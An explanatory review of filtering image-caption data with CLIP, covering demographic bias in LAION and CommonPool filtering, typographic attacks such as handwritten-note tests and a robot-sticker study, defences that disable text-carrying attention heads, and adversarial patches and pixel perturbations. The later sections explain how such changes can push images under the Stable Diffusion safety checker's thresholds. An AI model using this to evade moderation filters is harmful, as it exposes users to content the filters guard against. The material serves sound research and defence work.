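The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dataset builders extract each image with its alt-text, the description that a website's author attaches for screen readers and search engines. Many of these descriptions are file names or strings of advertising keywords. To remove bad matches, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, applied a simple rule:

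keep the pair if cos(v, c) ≥ 0.3

Here v is the embedding of the image and c the embedding of its caption. The team chose the threshold of 0.3 by looking at examples. For the larger *LAION-5B*, LAION lowered it to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for others. These lower thresholds still removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs.

A filter for web training data keeps an image if it is similar enough to its caption, whereas a moderation filter blocks an image if it is similar enough to a description of unwanted content. The training data filter measures only how well the caption fits the image, so it can keep a pornographic image with an accurate caption and will probably discard a harmless holiday photograph captioned "IMG_2041".

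The other filter judges whether the content is sexual. LAION tagged such images instead of removing them, so that users could decide what to do with them. The tags covered less than 1% of LAION-400M and 3% of LAION-5B. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) removed flagged pairs when they built CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs for comparing filtering methods. One program searched the captions for obscene or threatening language, and an embedding classifier checked the images. Together they removed about 19% of the 16.8 billion pairs the team had downloaded.

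That classifier was trained on the same examples as LAION's, which in the audit flagged harmless photographs of women far more often than those of men. It may therefore have removed many harmless pictures of women before anyone counted who was in CommonPool.

### Better models from fewer pairs

The case for filtering by caption is that it produces more accurate models. Gadre and colleagues trained the same kind of CLIP model on differently filtered versions of CommonPool, with the same amount of computing each time:

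| Training data | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further filter | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's English rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Best 30% by caption similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Best 30%, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Keeping a random part of the pool did not help, so the gains come from the choice of pairs rather than their smaller number. The last row somewhat overstates the benefit of the method, because a filter that selects pictures like those in ImageNet should raise the score on ImageNet. The average over all 38 tests rose less, by 4 points.

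Filtering by caption similarity has remained hard to outperform. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tests a filter that favours informative captions. This filter works better than no filtering, but not better than filtering by caption similarity. LAION's collections are still the most common choice for reproducing CLIP, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

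### Who fails the caption test

None of the 38 tests measures which people the filter removes. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined this on a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs. They kept the 30% with the highest caption similarity, a threshold of 0.243 with CLIP ViT-L/14, and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

CommonPool has no labels for who appears in a picture, so the researchers inferred groups from several kinds of clues:

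- **Text:** They searched captions for identity words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "women".
- **Images:** They ran Amazon's face-analysis program, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. As a check, they also compared the CLIP embeddings of these faces with those of the Chicago portraits, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race.
- **Places:** They detected each caption's language, and looked at the country endings of web addresses and the locations of servers.
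- **Websites:** They compared individual sites, and sorted others into categories with a service from the internet company Cloudflare.

Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" failed the filter much more often than captions with other identity words. The comparison matters because captions with identity words generally did well. For example, 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed, twice the overall rate. The gap may be partly because a picture usually shows whether someone is a woman but not whether she is bisexual. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the other identity words included religions, which are often just as hard to see in a picture.

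After this filtering, the training data contains fewer examples of these words in ordinary use. The result doesn't show that a moderation filter would block more LGBTQ+ content, because an image can have low similarity to its caption without having high similarity to "nude".

English captions passed the filter 48% of the time, and the overall pass rate of 30% implies that captions in other languages passed only about 20% of the time. English therefore rose from 35.5% of the sample to about 57% of the filtered data. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so the filter partly measured whether CLIP could process the caption's language. These figures may not carry over to LAION-5B, because LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP for non-English captions.

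Pairs from Western web domains and servers also passed more often. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the regional gap shrank and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap.

Stock photo sites, which sell pictures and need literal descriptions so that customers can find them, had the highest pass rates. Differences in captions between sites could also explain some of the results for groups of people. If pictures of one group come more often from sites with careful captions, even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that a person's identity caused a picture to fail.

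### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already scarce in the raw data also has a lower pass rate. The effect on the group's share is easy to calculate:

share after filtering = share before × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

In the single-face images, Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after. The share of female faces fell from about 41% to 38%. The pass rate for male faces was only 3.8 percentage points higher, but this had a noticeable effect because both rates were low (about 28.6% and 24.8%, calculated from the published figures).

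The check with the Chicago portraits gave a similar but weaker result. The filter kept 27.6% of male faces (847 of 3,070) and 24.9% of female faces (608 of 2,444). With samples of this size, the true gap could be from about 0.4 to 5 percentage points.

Among young people, female faces were both more common and more likely to pass the filter, while the reverse was true among people over 20. Filtering therefore made older women, who were already scarce, even scarcer, which fits the idea of amplification well.

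Race fits it less well. About two thirds of the faces most resembled the portraits of White people, but faces classified as Black had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The method for classifying race was also less reliable than the one for gender. On portraits held back for testing, it was right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

### Explicit captions that got through

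Hong and colleagues also found sexual material that CommonPool's developers had meant to remove. Of roughly 400,000 pairs from websites that Cloudflare had categorized, 4,104 came from sites it classed as NSFW, a category that here included violence and extremism as well as pornography. The researchers read the captions of these pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit. All 211 had passed the caption check, but the researchers did not look at the images, so the count only suggests what the image classifier missed.

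The 211 captions scale up to about 6.8 million across all of CommonPool. The paper gives a 95% range of 6.3 to 7.2 million, which is too narrow for a count of 211. A simple calculation gives about 5.8 to 7.7 million, and the real uncertainty is larger because the team sampled whole websites. The total is probably an underestimate because it leaves out captions in other languages and explicit material on sites in other categories.

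The caption-similarity filter then removed all but 11 of the 211 explicit captions. This was a side effect, and only a partial one, since about a quarter of all pairs from the NSFW sites passed, compared with 30% for the whole sample. Five of the explicit captions contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to look at those images. In 2023, investigator David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, some of which LAION's classifier had not tagged, and LAION withdrew the dataset that December.

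### Filtering with CLIP to train models like CLIP

Within weeks of LAION-400M's release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, objected to using CLIP to select data for models like CLIP, a practice they called "data-incest". They also pointed out that OpenAI's documentation put any deployed use of CLIP out of scope.

Their best-known example is a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave it a similarity of 0.28 to a caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and 0.31 to one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag. LAION's threshold of 0.3 would reject the accurate caption and accept the sexist one. However, the second caption also mentions the smile and the jumpsuit in the picture, and those details may have raised the score more than "housewife" did, so a fairer test would change only that word.

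The same team found LAION's NSFW tags unreliable. Of 34,516 image-caption pairs with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, in the caption, 34% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. LAION had tagged only 164 of these 11,782 pairs as NSFW and had marked 79% as unlikely to be. The word list was crude, and if it matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo". Even with many false matches, though, there would be many more than 164 pornographic pairs.

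The feedback loop that worried Birhane and colleagues has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains CLIP on captioned web images, and CLIP learns the associations in the captions.
2. A dataset builder uses CLIP to score new pairs. Captions that agree with the learned associations score higher, so the filter keeps more of them.
3. Developers train a new model on the filtered pairs, in which those associations are more common than on the web at large.
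4. Someone uses the new model to filter the next dataset, and the process starts again from the second step.

OpenAI's face test supports the first step. For the second, Hong and colleagues found that captions with "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they also had words for men rather than words for women, while captions with "queen" or "girl" showed the reverse. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because they picked out the words with the widest gaps.

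The survey by Ghate and colleagues gives the third step broader but less direct support. Models trained on data selected by a neural network showed associations about 0.6 standard deviations stronger than models trained on baseline datasets. That figure combines tests on race, gender and age with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than it does insects, so part of the increase may come from models learning ordinary associations better.

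The loop does not necessarily increase the bias with each generation of models. A new dataset usually starts from a fresh crawl of the web, so women's share would not shrink by the same factor every time. For the bias to grow, the new model would have to score some groups' captions lower than the old one did. Researchers could test this by training several generations and measuring the pass rates after each.

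### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a similar problem with a filter that removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. The filter used classifiers trained on labelled images and set to miss as few of these images as possible. It removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

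To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

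These cuts lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 9%. In CommonPool, the caption filter lowered the ratio of female to male faces by about 13%, although it was unrelated to sexual content. The comparison is rough because one ratio counts words and the other counts faces, but a filter meant only to improve quality can evidently change the mix of people as much as a safety filter.

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small classifier built on CLIP looked at an image, x, and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. The weight was:

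w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

Suppose the data is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of what is left. Dividing each animal's original share by its share after filtering gives a weight of (1/2) / (1/3), or 1.5, for a dog and (1/2) / (2/3), or 0.75, for a cat. Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

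With these weights, the changes in "woman" and "man" both shrank to about 1%. But the weights can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely, and they are meant only to match the unfiltered data, in which "a ceo" was already more often a man.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict than for its previous generator and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual content. This left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

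### Mixing rejected pairs back in

A newer procedure for caption filtering doesn't discard pairs permanently. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, start with an untrained CLIP model instead of OpenAI's, because a pretrained model passes on its biases to the data it selects. They train it on everything for a while, use it to select the 30% or 40% of pairs with the highest caption similarity, and then continue training on a mixture in which those pairs count double. After each round the model scores the whole dataset again, so a pair it rejected early can still be selected later.

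The researchers keep the rejected pairs because a model that trains only on the pairs it selects can drift towards easy examples. Keeping them should also limit exclusion amplification. With the pass rates for faces in CommonPool, an average female face would have a weight of 1.248 and an average male face 1.286. The male surplus would rise from 42.1% to about 46%, compared with 63.9% if the rejected pairs were discarded.

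In small experiments with about 11.5 million pairs, the procedure produced better models than training on all the data or on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested performance on general recognition and retrieval tasks. They did not measure pass rates by group, which could differ between a model trained this way and OpenAI's.

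## Misleading text inside images

CLIP responds to the words in a picture as well as to the objects. When OpenAI researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). According to Gizmodo, CLIP gave this wrong answer a higher confidence score than its answer for the unlabeled apple.

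A typographic attack misleads a model with words placed in the image. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out that this takes only pen and paper, whereas other attacks on image models use patterns that a program has to compute. Harmless pictures often contain words too, so a filter built on CLIP could also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it.

### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

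The cause lies in the later layers of the image encoder. A neural network is made of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a higher number when a certain pattern is present in the input. Goh and colleagues studied units near the end of the encoder in several versions of CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders and Spider-Man, comic drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A unit in an older network, by contrast, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

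CLIP's training encourages such units to develop. Its loss falls when an image's embedding is close to its caption's, and the caption of a shop sign photograph probably often repeats the sign's text. In those cases, recognizing the written word helps as much as recognizing the object would. The loss doesn't require the encoder to distinguish a written name from the object it names, so both can push the embedding in much the same direction.

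To measure the effect, the researchers pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, always in the same places. They counted a success when the pasted word turned the top category into the one they were aiming for. Some of the results were:

| Written text | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
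| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks using misleading text succeeded 97% of the time. In one example, the top category for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and "pizza" scored 83.7%. The researchers had picked words that seemed likely to work, so an average word would probably be less effective.

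These success rates come from linear classifiers trained on labeled CLIP image features, not from comparisons with text descriptions. Words written in an image can therefore mislead classifiers trained on embeddings as well as similarity filters.

### A test with handwritten notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses a less crude test than pasting a word eight times over a picture. Its 1,162 photographs show everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with one English word or short phrase written by hand. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words.

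The researchers made two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving it blank. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a digital font, in the colour of the original ink. Any difference in a model's answers should therefore come from the writing and not from the object, the lighting or the note.

The team tested 99 contrastive models, including CLIP and OpenCLIP. Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, so random guessing would be right half the time. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with handwriting than with a blank note, and 36 points lower with digital text. The 26-point drop is sometimes reported as "26%", but the relative loss would be slightly larger, since most models were almost always right when the note was blank.

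The average hides large differences between models, as these accuracies in percent show:

| Encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
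| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion's safety checker and LAION's embedding classifier, matched about 60% of the photographs to the handwritten word instead of the object. OpenAI's models did worse than the others at every size, so an average over 99 models understates the problem for filters that use OpenAI's models.

Larger notes lowered accuracy more, and the correlation was strong. The number of parameters in a model made no noticeable difference.

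Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text misleads models as well as handwriting does, which would make it a fair substitute in tests. Against contrastive models, it was more effective. Among those models that were right at least 90% of the time when the note was blank, handwriting misled the model on an average of 359 photographs and digital text on 495. Digital text also misled the model on 341 of those 359 photographs. For moderation, the higher figure may be more relevant, because memes, screenshots and posters usually contain printed or digital text.

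### How training affects the weakness

Training data made a large difference to accuracy. OpenCLIP's developers trained the same encoder, ViT-B/16, on several datasets. When they used unfiltered image-caption pairs from CommonPool's second-largest version, "large", the encoder was right on 88.7% of the photographs with handwriting. Accuracy fell to 71.2% when they kept only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as most similar. It was 91% to 92% when they instead selected captions or images related to ImageNet's categories.

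Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering training data with OpenAI's CLIP passes on CLIP's susceptibility to misleading text to models trained on that data. This is plausible, because a picture with its own caption printed on it should have a high similarity to that caption, so the filter would favour such pictures. A model trained on them would be trained more to match written words. Gadre and colleagues found that filtering by caption similarity improves accuracy on general tests, so dataset builders may be unknowingly accepting this weakness in exchange for better accuracy.

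Training the encoder on more data didn't help. It scored about 69% when trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B. It scored 80.1% with the smaller version of the DataComp dataset and 68.4% with the larger one. Some of the more resistant models may have resisted the misleading text only because they were worse at recognizing words.

A ViT encoder cuts the picture into small squares, and encoders with smaller squares were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they preserve the shapes of letters better. SigLIP, which uses a different loss, did better than CLIP when both were trained on the same data (75.8% versus 69.0%).

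### Why a larger language model helps

Some newer models connect an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of them the same choice between the object and the written word. The LLaVA models are especially informative because they all use the same OpenAI encoder. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
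|---|---|---|
| The encoder alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |

The researchers conclude that a larger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. They don't establish how, but one likely reason is that LLaVA's encoder gives the language model a separate representation of each part of the picture instead of a single embedding. Information about the clock is therefore still available alongside information about the note, and a capable language model can use both to determine that the question is about the object. The larger models also did better on tests of reading text in images, so their resistance to the attack did not come from ignoring the words.

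Larger models aren't always more resistant to misleading text. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the largest LLaVA. Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion, and 81.7% with 27 billion. GPT-4o did best, losing only 2.7 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Replacing the encoder was less successful. In a preliminary experiment, the team gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better in their own test and kept the language model and training the same. The new version was not clearly more robust and performed worse overall.

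### Switching off the parts that carry text

A filter that uses CLIP's embedding has no language model to correct it, so most defences change CLIP itself. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the image encoder that carry written words. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal numbers after each layer, one to name the object and another to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers.

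The parts responsible are attention heads. Each layer of the encoder has several, and they move information from the squares of the picture into a summary that becomes the embedding. The method finds and disables the relevant ones in four steps:

1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measure how much of each head's attention falls on it. A head's score, T, is

T = Σₓ (attention to the text in picture x / attention to all of picture x)

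2. Rank the heads by this score and switch off the highest one, by setting what it adds to the summary to zero.
3. Keep it off if the model gets better at naming objects in pictures with misleading text. Otherwise switch it back on.
4. Move on to the next head. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

This needs labelled pictures to measure accuracy but no retraining. It disabled at most about 10% of the heads.

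Hufe and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that leaves the encoders alone and puts a learned token in front of each text label. These are the accuracies in percent for OpenCLIP ViT-L. The first three columns are tests with real typographic attacks, and the last three are ordinary pictures of objects, food and aircraft:

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 | Food-101 | Aircraft |
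|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 36.4 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
| Dyslexify | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 34.6 |

Dyslexify gained 10 to 17 points on pictures with misleading text and lost 0.2 to 1.7 on ordinary ones. Neither defence was better in every case. The large difference on Disentangling is less certain than it looks, because that set has only 180 photographs of 20 objects.

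Dyslexify also worked on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered that model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify restored up to 19. It may be less effective for models such as LLaVA, because written words can still reach the language model through the representations of individual parts of the image.

### Suppressing features instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) intervene at a finer level in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of features from a long list, only a small share of which are active at a time. The list for CLIP ViT-B/32 had 49,152 features. The researchers selected features that were more active when a picture had misleading text on it, added others that pointed in similar directions, and set all 495 to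 zero.

The autoencoder raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, but lowered it by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet. The paper describes the result as state of the art, but Defense-Prefix did slightly better on two of the three tests. PAINT has 110 photographs, so the autoencoder's lead of one percentage point there amounts to about one photograph. Defense-Prefix changes the text side and the autoencoder changes the image side, so the two can work together, and they reached 88% on Disentangling when combined.

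### Finding the heads without labels

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by breaking down each attention head's output into features and using those features to identify which heads process text.

One of their two measures, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between all the pictures that activate a feature. The score is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because those pictures look alike, and low for one that responds to certain letters, because those pictures have little in common except similar words. Heads with unusually low average scores probably process text. The second measure, the Text Attribution Score, estimates how much a feature depends on the part of the picture where the researchers placed text.

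The defence then stops those heads from passing on information from the picture. An adaptive version does this only when a head is unusually active:

switch off head i if (φᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ > θ

Here φᵢ is the strength of the head's output for the current picture, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its average and standard deviation on pictures without text. The researchers choose the cut-off θ for each model.

This table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. The fourth test, ImageNet-100-Text-D, is a set of pictures to which an image editor added text:

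| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Text Attribution Score | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
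| Text Attribution Score, adaptive | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

The new method's advantage over Dyslexify depends on which Dyslexify results are used. The table shows results from Liu and colleagues' own evaluation of Dyslexify. Dyslexify's developers, who used more data, reported higher averages: 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT. The new method clearly beats those averages only on Disentangling.

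"Label-free" describes the Clarity Score better than the rest of the work, because the researchers set the cut-off for the Text Attribution Score with a small sample of pictures with added text, and tuned the adaptive versions for accuracy on labelled pictures with added text. The drop in performance on ordinary pictures also varied by model. One version of the defence lowered the largest encoder's performance by 2.9 points, and the adaptive rule reduced this drop to 0.4.

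All of these defences leave many errors. Even at the best average accuracy on RTA-100, the models misclassified about 29% of the photographs, though the text may not have caused all of those errors.

### A written word that passes a threshold

In nearly all of these tests, the model chose between names of objects. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) used a setup closer to a similarity filter, although it studied household robots. In simulation, a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. CLIP compared each object detected by the robot's camera with the target's name. If the highest similarity passed 0.28, the robot treated that object as its target.

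The researchers chose the threshold from scores without an attack, which were between 0.28 and 0.30 for the right object and between 0.17 and 0.25 for other objects. They then placed a sticker with the target's name on the robot's route, where the robot would reach it before the real object. In 40 of 59 trials, the sticker's score passed the threshold and the robot picked up the wrong thing. It took the sticker in 37 of these trials. In the other three, it took a knife in front of the sticker because the written word was visible in the background.

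The weakness persists in systems that use CLIP, five years after the apple and iPod example. The study also shows that a written word can raise an image's absolute similarity to a label, not just its similarity relative to other labels. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that no threshold could have solved the problem, because the written name and the real object scored in the same range. In the other 19 trials, the sticker's score never passed the threshold, which the researchers attribute to viewing angle, occlusion and poor visibility.

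The simulation has limits as evidence. The robot's original software doesn't use CLIP and isn't open to this attack, so the researchers added CLIP to represent other systems that use it. The 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could do all or nearly all of the task without interference. The sticker often filled much of the image that CLIP compared with the target's name, whereas a word in an uploaded photograph may be small.

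### From object names to harm descriptions

Hufe and colleagues list content moderation among the uses of CLIP where the weakness is a safety problem. But none of these studies tested a moderation filter, so any conclusion about moderation is an inference from tests on objects.

An example from Westerhoff and colleagues shows why forced-choice results don't carry over directly. Given a photograph of a clock with the word "taxi" beside it, the model's output was 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock". If the model scales similarities by 100, as CLIP does, the gap between the two is only about 0.02. The percentages don't reveal how it arose. Here are two possibilities, with invented similarities:

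| | "clock" | "taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank note | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| With "taxi", first possibility | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| With "taxi", second possibility | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Both possibilities give the same answer in a forced choice, but they give different results under a threshold of 0.24. If "clock" is a harm description, the filter still blocks the picture in the first case but not in the second. If "taxi" is the harm description instead, the filter blocks a harmless picture of a clock because of the word alone in the first case, and lets it through in the second.

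An unrelated word in a picture can therefore change which label a model picks from a list without hiding the picture from a filter that uses thresholds. To get past that filter, the word would have to push the picture's similarity below the threshold for every harm description the picture had matched. The word plausibly lowers these scores somewhat, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, and an embedding that turns towards one concept often turns away from others. But the published accuracies don't show how far the scores fall. A filter that must choose between harmful and harmless labels is more vulnerable, since a small change in the gap between their scores is enough to reverse its decision.

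There is somewhat better evidence for the opposite error, in which a filter blocks a harmless picture because of the words in it. In the robot study, a written word raised a score past a threshold. Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses harm descriptions such as "18+", "sex" and "nude", which also appear in print. A photograph of an age-limit sign or a sexual health leaflet could match them without showing any nudity. A violence filter might react the same way to a newspaper front page or a placard at a protest against violence.

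The word in the image doesn't have to be sensitive. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP images of single English words, the image of "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 to the image of "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". This figure isn't comparable with a filter's threshold, because it compares two images of words after subtracting what all such images have in common. But it suggests that a banner reading "Muslims" could be closer to the description "terrorist" than a similar banner with a different word. This would add to the association that Hamidieh and colleagues found between that description and Middle Eastern faces.

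CLIP recognizes written words, so LAION's keyword search for images to train its embedding classifier could have returned pictures with "porn" or "sexy" printed on them, such as advertisements. If LAION labelled these pictures NSFW, the classifier may also have learned to treat the text itself as a sign of sexual content. Inspecting the training images would settle this.

### The cost of ignoring text

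Disabling the heads that carry text should reduce both kinds of error, but sometimes the text is what makes an image harmful, as with a racist slogan on a plain background. Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that responds to both hate speech and sexual content, and a filter for hateful images may depend on signals like this. Disabling the heads would do less harm to a filter that looks only for nudity. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of recognizing text. An operator who needs both resistance to manipulation and text recognition could pair an altered model with a separate program that extracts the words and checks them against the policy.

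The defences also change the similarities that a filter's thresholds depend on. Defense-Prefix alters the embeddings of the descriptions, so every score may shift, even for pictures without text. Dyslexify and the sparse autoencoder alter the embeddings of images. Scores can change even when accuracy in choosing between objects falls by less than one percentage point. The adaptive version of the label-free method should disturb ordinary pictures least, because it acts only when a head is unusually active. However, many ordinary pictures contain some text. Hufe and colleagues found that the head most sensitive to writing also responded to watermarks and copyright notices in ImageNet pictures. As with the corrections for bias, an operator would need to set new thresholds. The operator would also need to measure errors separately for pictures with and without words.

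## Adversarial patches and small pixel changes

Two other attacks on CLIP use patterns that a program computes by running the image model, or a similar one, many times. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the picture and changes the model's answer wherever it is placed. An adversarial perturbation changes many or all of the pixels, each by too little for a person to notice.

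### A sticker that outweighs the rest of the picture

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, an object classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had adjusted the sticker's pattern by computer until it worked across many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so an attacker can use it without knowing what else will be in the scene. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective.

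The researchers think the attack works because a classifier gives one label to a picture that may contain several things. It therefore learns to label the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than a real object. CLIP also makes a single embedding of the whole picture, so a patch could plausibly dominate it in the same way.

Printed patches are less reliable than the banana example suggests. The patch had to be larger to mislead models that the program had not used, and it misled a phone app only when it filled a significant part of the image. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) also reports that patches don't consistently mislead classifiers in the physical world, because camera viewpoint and other conditions vary.

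### Why a change too small to see can cross a threshold

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. Researchers describe the size of a perturbation by the largest change it makes to any of these values, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4. According to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), changes of 2/255 are invisible, while a person who looks closely might notice changes of 4/255.

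CLIP ViT-L/14 takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 such values. For small changes, the effect on a similarity score is roughly a sum:

change in score ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change to value i, and gᵢ is the sensitivity of the score to that value. In random noise, some terms raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. An attacker's program chooses the changes so that all the terms move the score in the same direction. If the score were equally sensitive to every value, these changes would move it about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as typical random noise of the same size. A filter can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on images altered in this way.

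The score doesn't have far to go, either. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality that limits how much a similarity can change when an embedding moves. For embeddings of length 1, it has a simple form:

|cos(v′, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ |v′ − v|

The embedding of the rugby photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to that of the harm description "violence", only 0.01 above a threshold of 0.24. For the photograph to pass, its embedding must move by at least 0.01, and a move barely larger than that is enough if it is in the right direction. For comparison, two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart. The move corresponds to an angle of about 0.6 degrees, while the whole band from 0.13 to 0.22, in which dbzer0 found most scores, covers only about 5 degrees.

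Defenders can also use the inequality. If no small change to the pixels can move the embedding by more than 0.01, then no such change can hide a picture whose similarity score exceeds the threshold by more than 0.01. The main defence is meant to limit this movement.

A filter with several harm descriptions is somewhat harder to evade, because the image has to score below every threshold. But the 17 descriptions in Stable Diffusion's safety checker all concern nudity or sex, so a change that makes the image's embedding less similar to one of them probably makes it less similar to most of the others.

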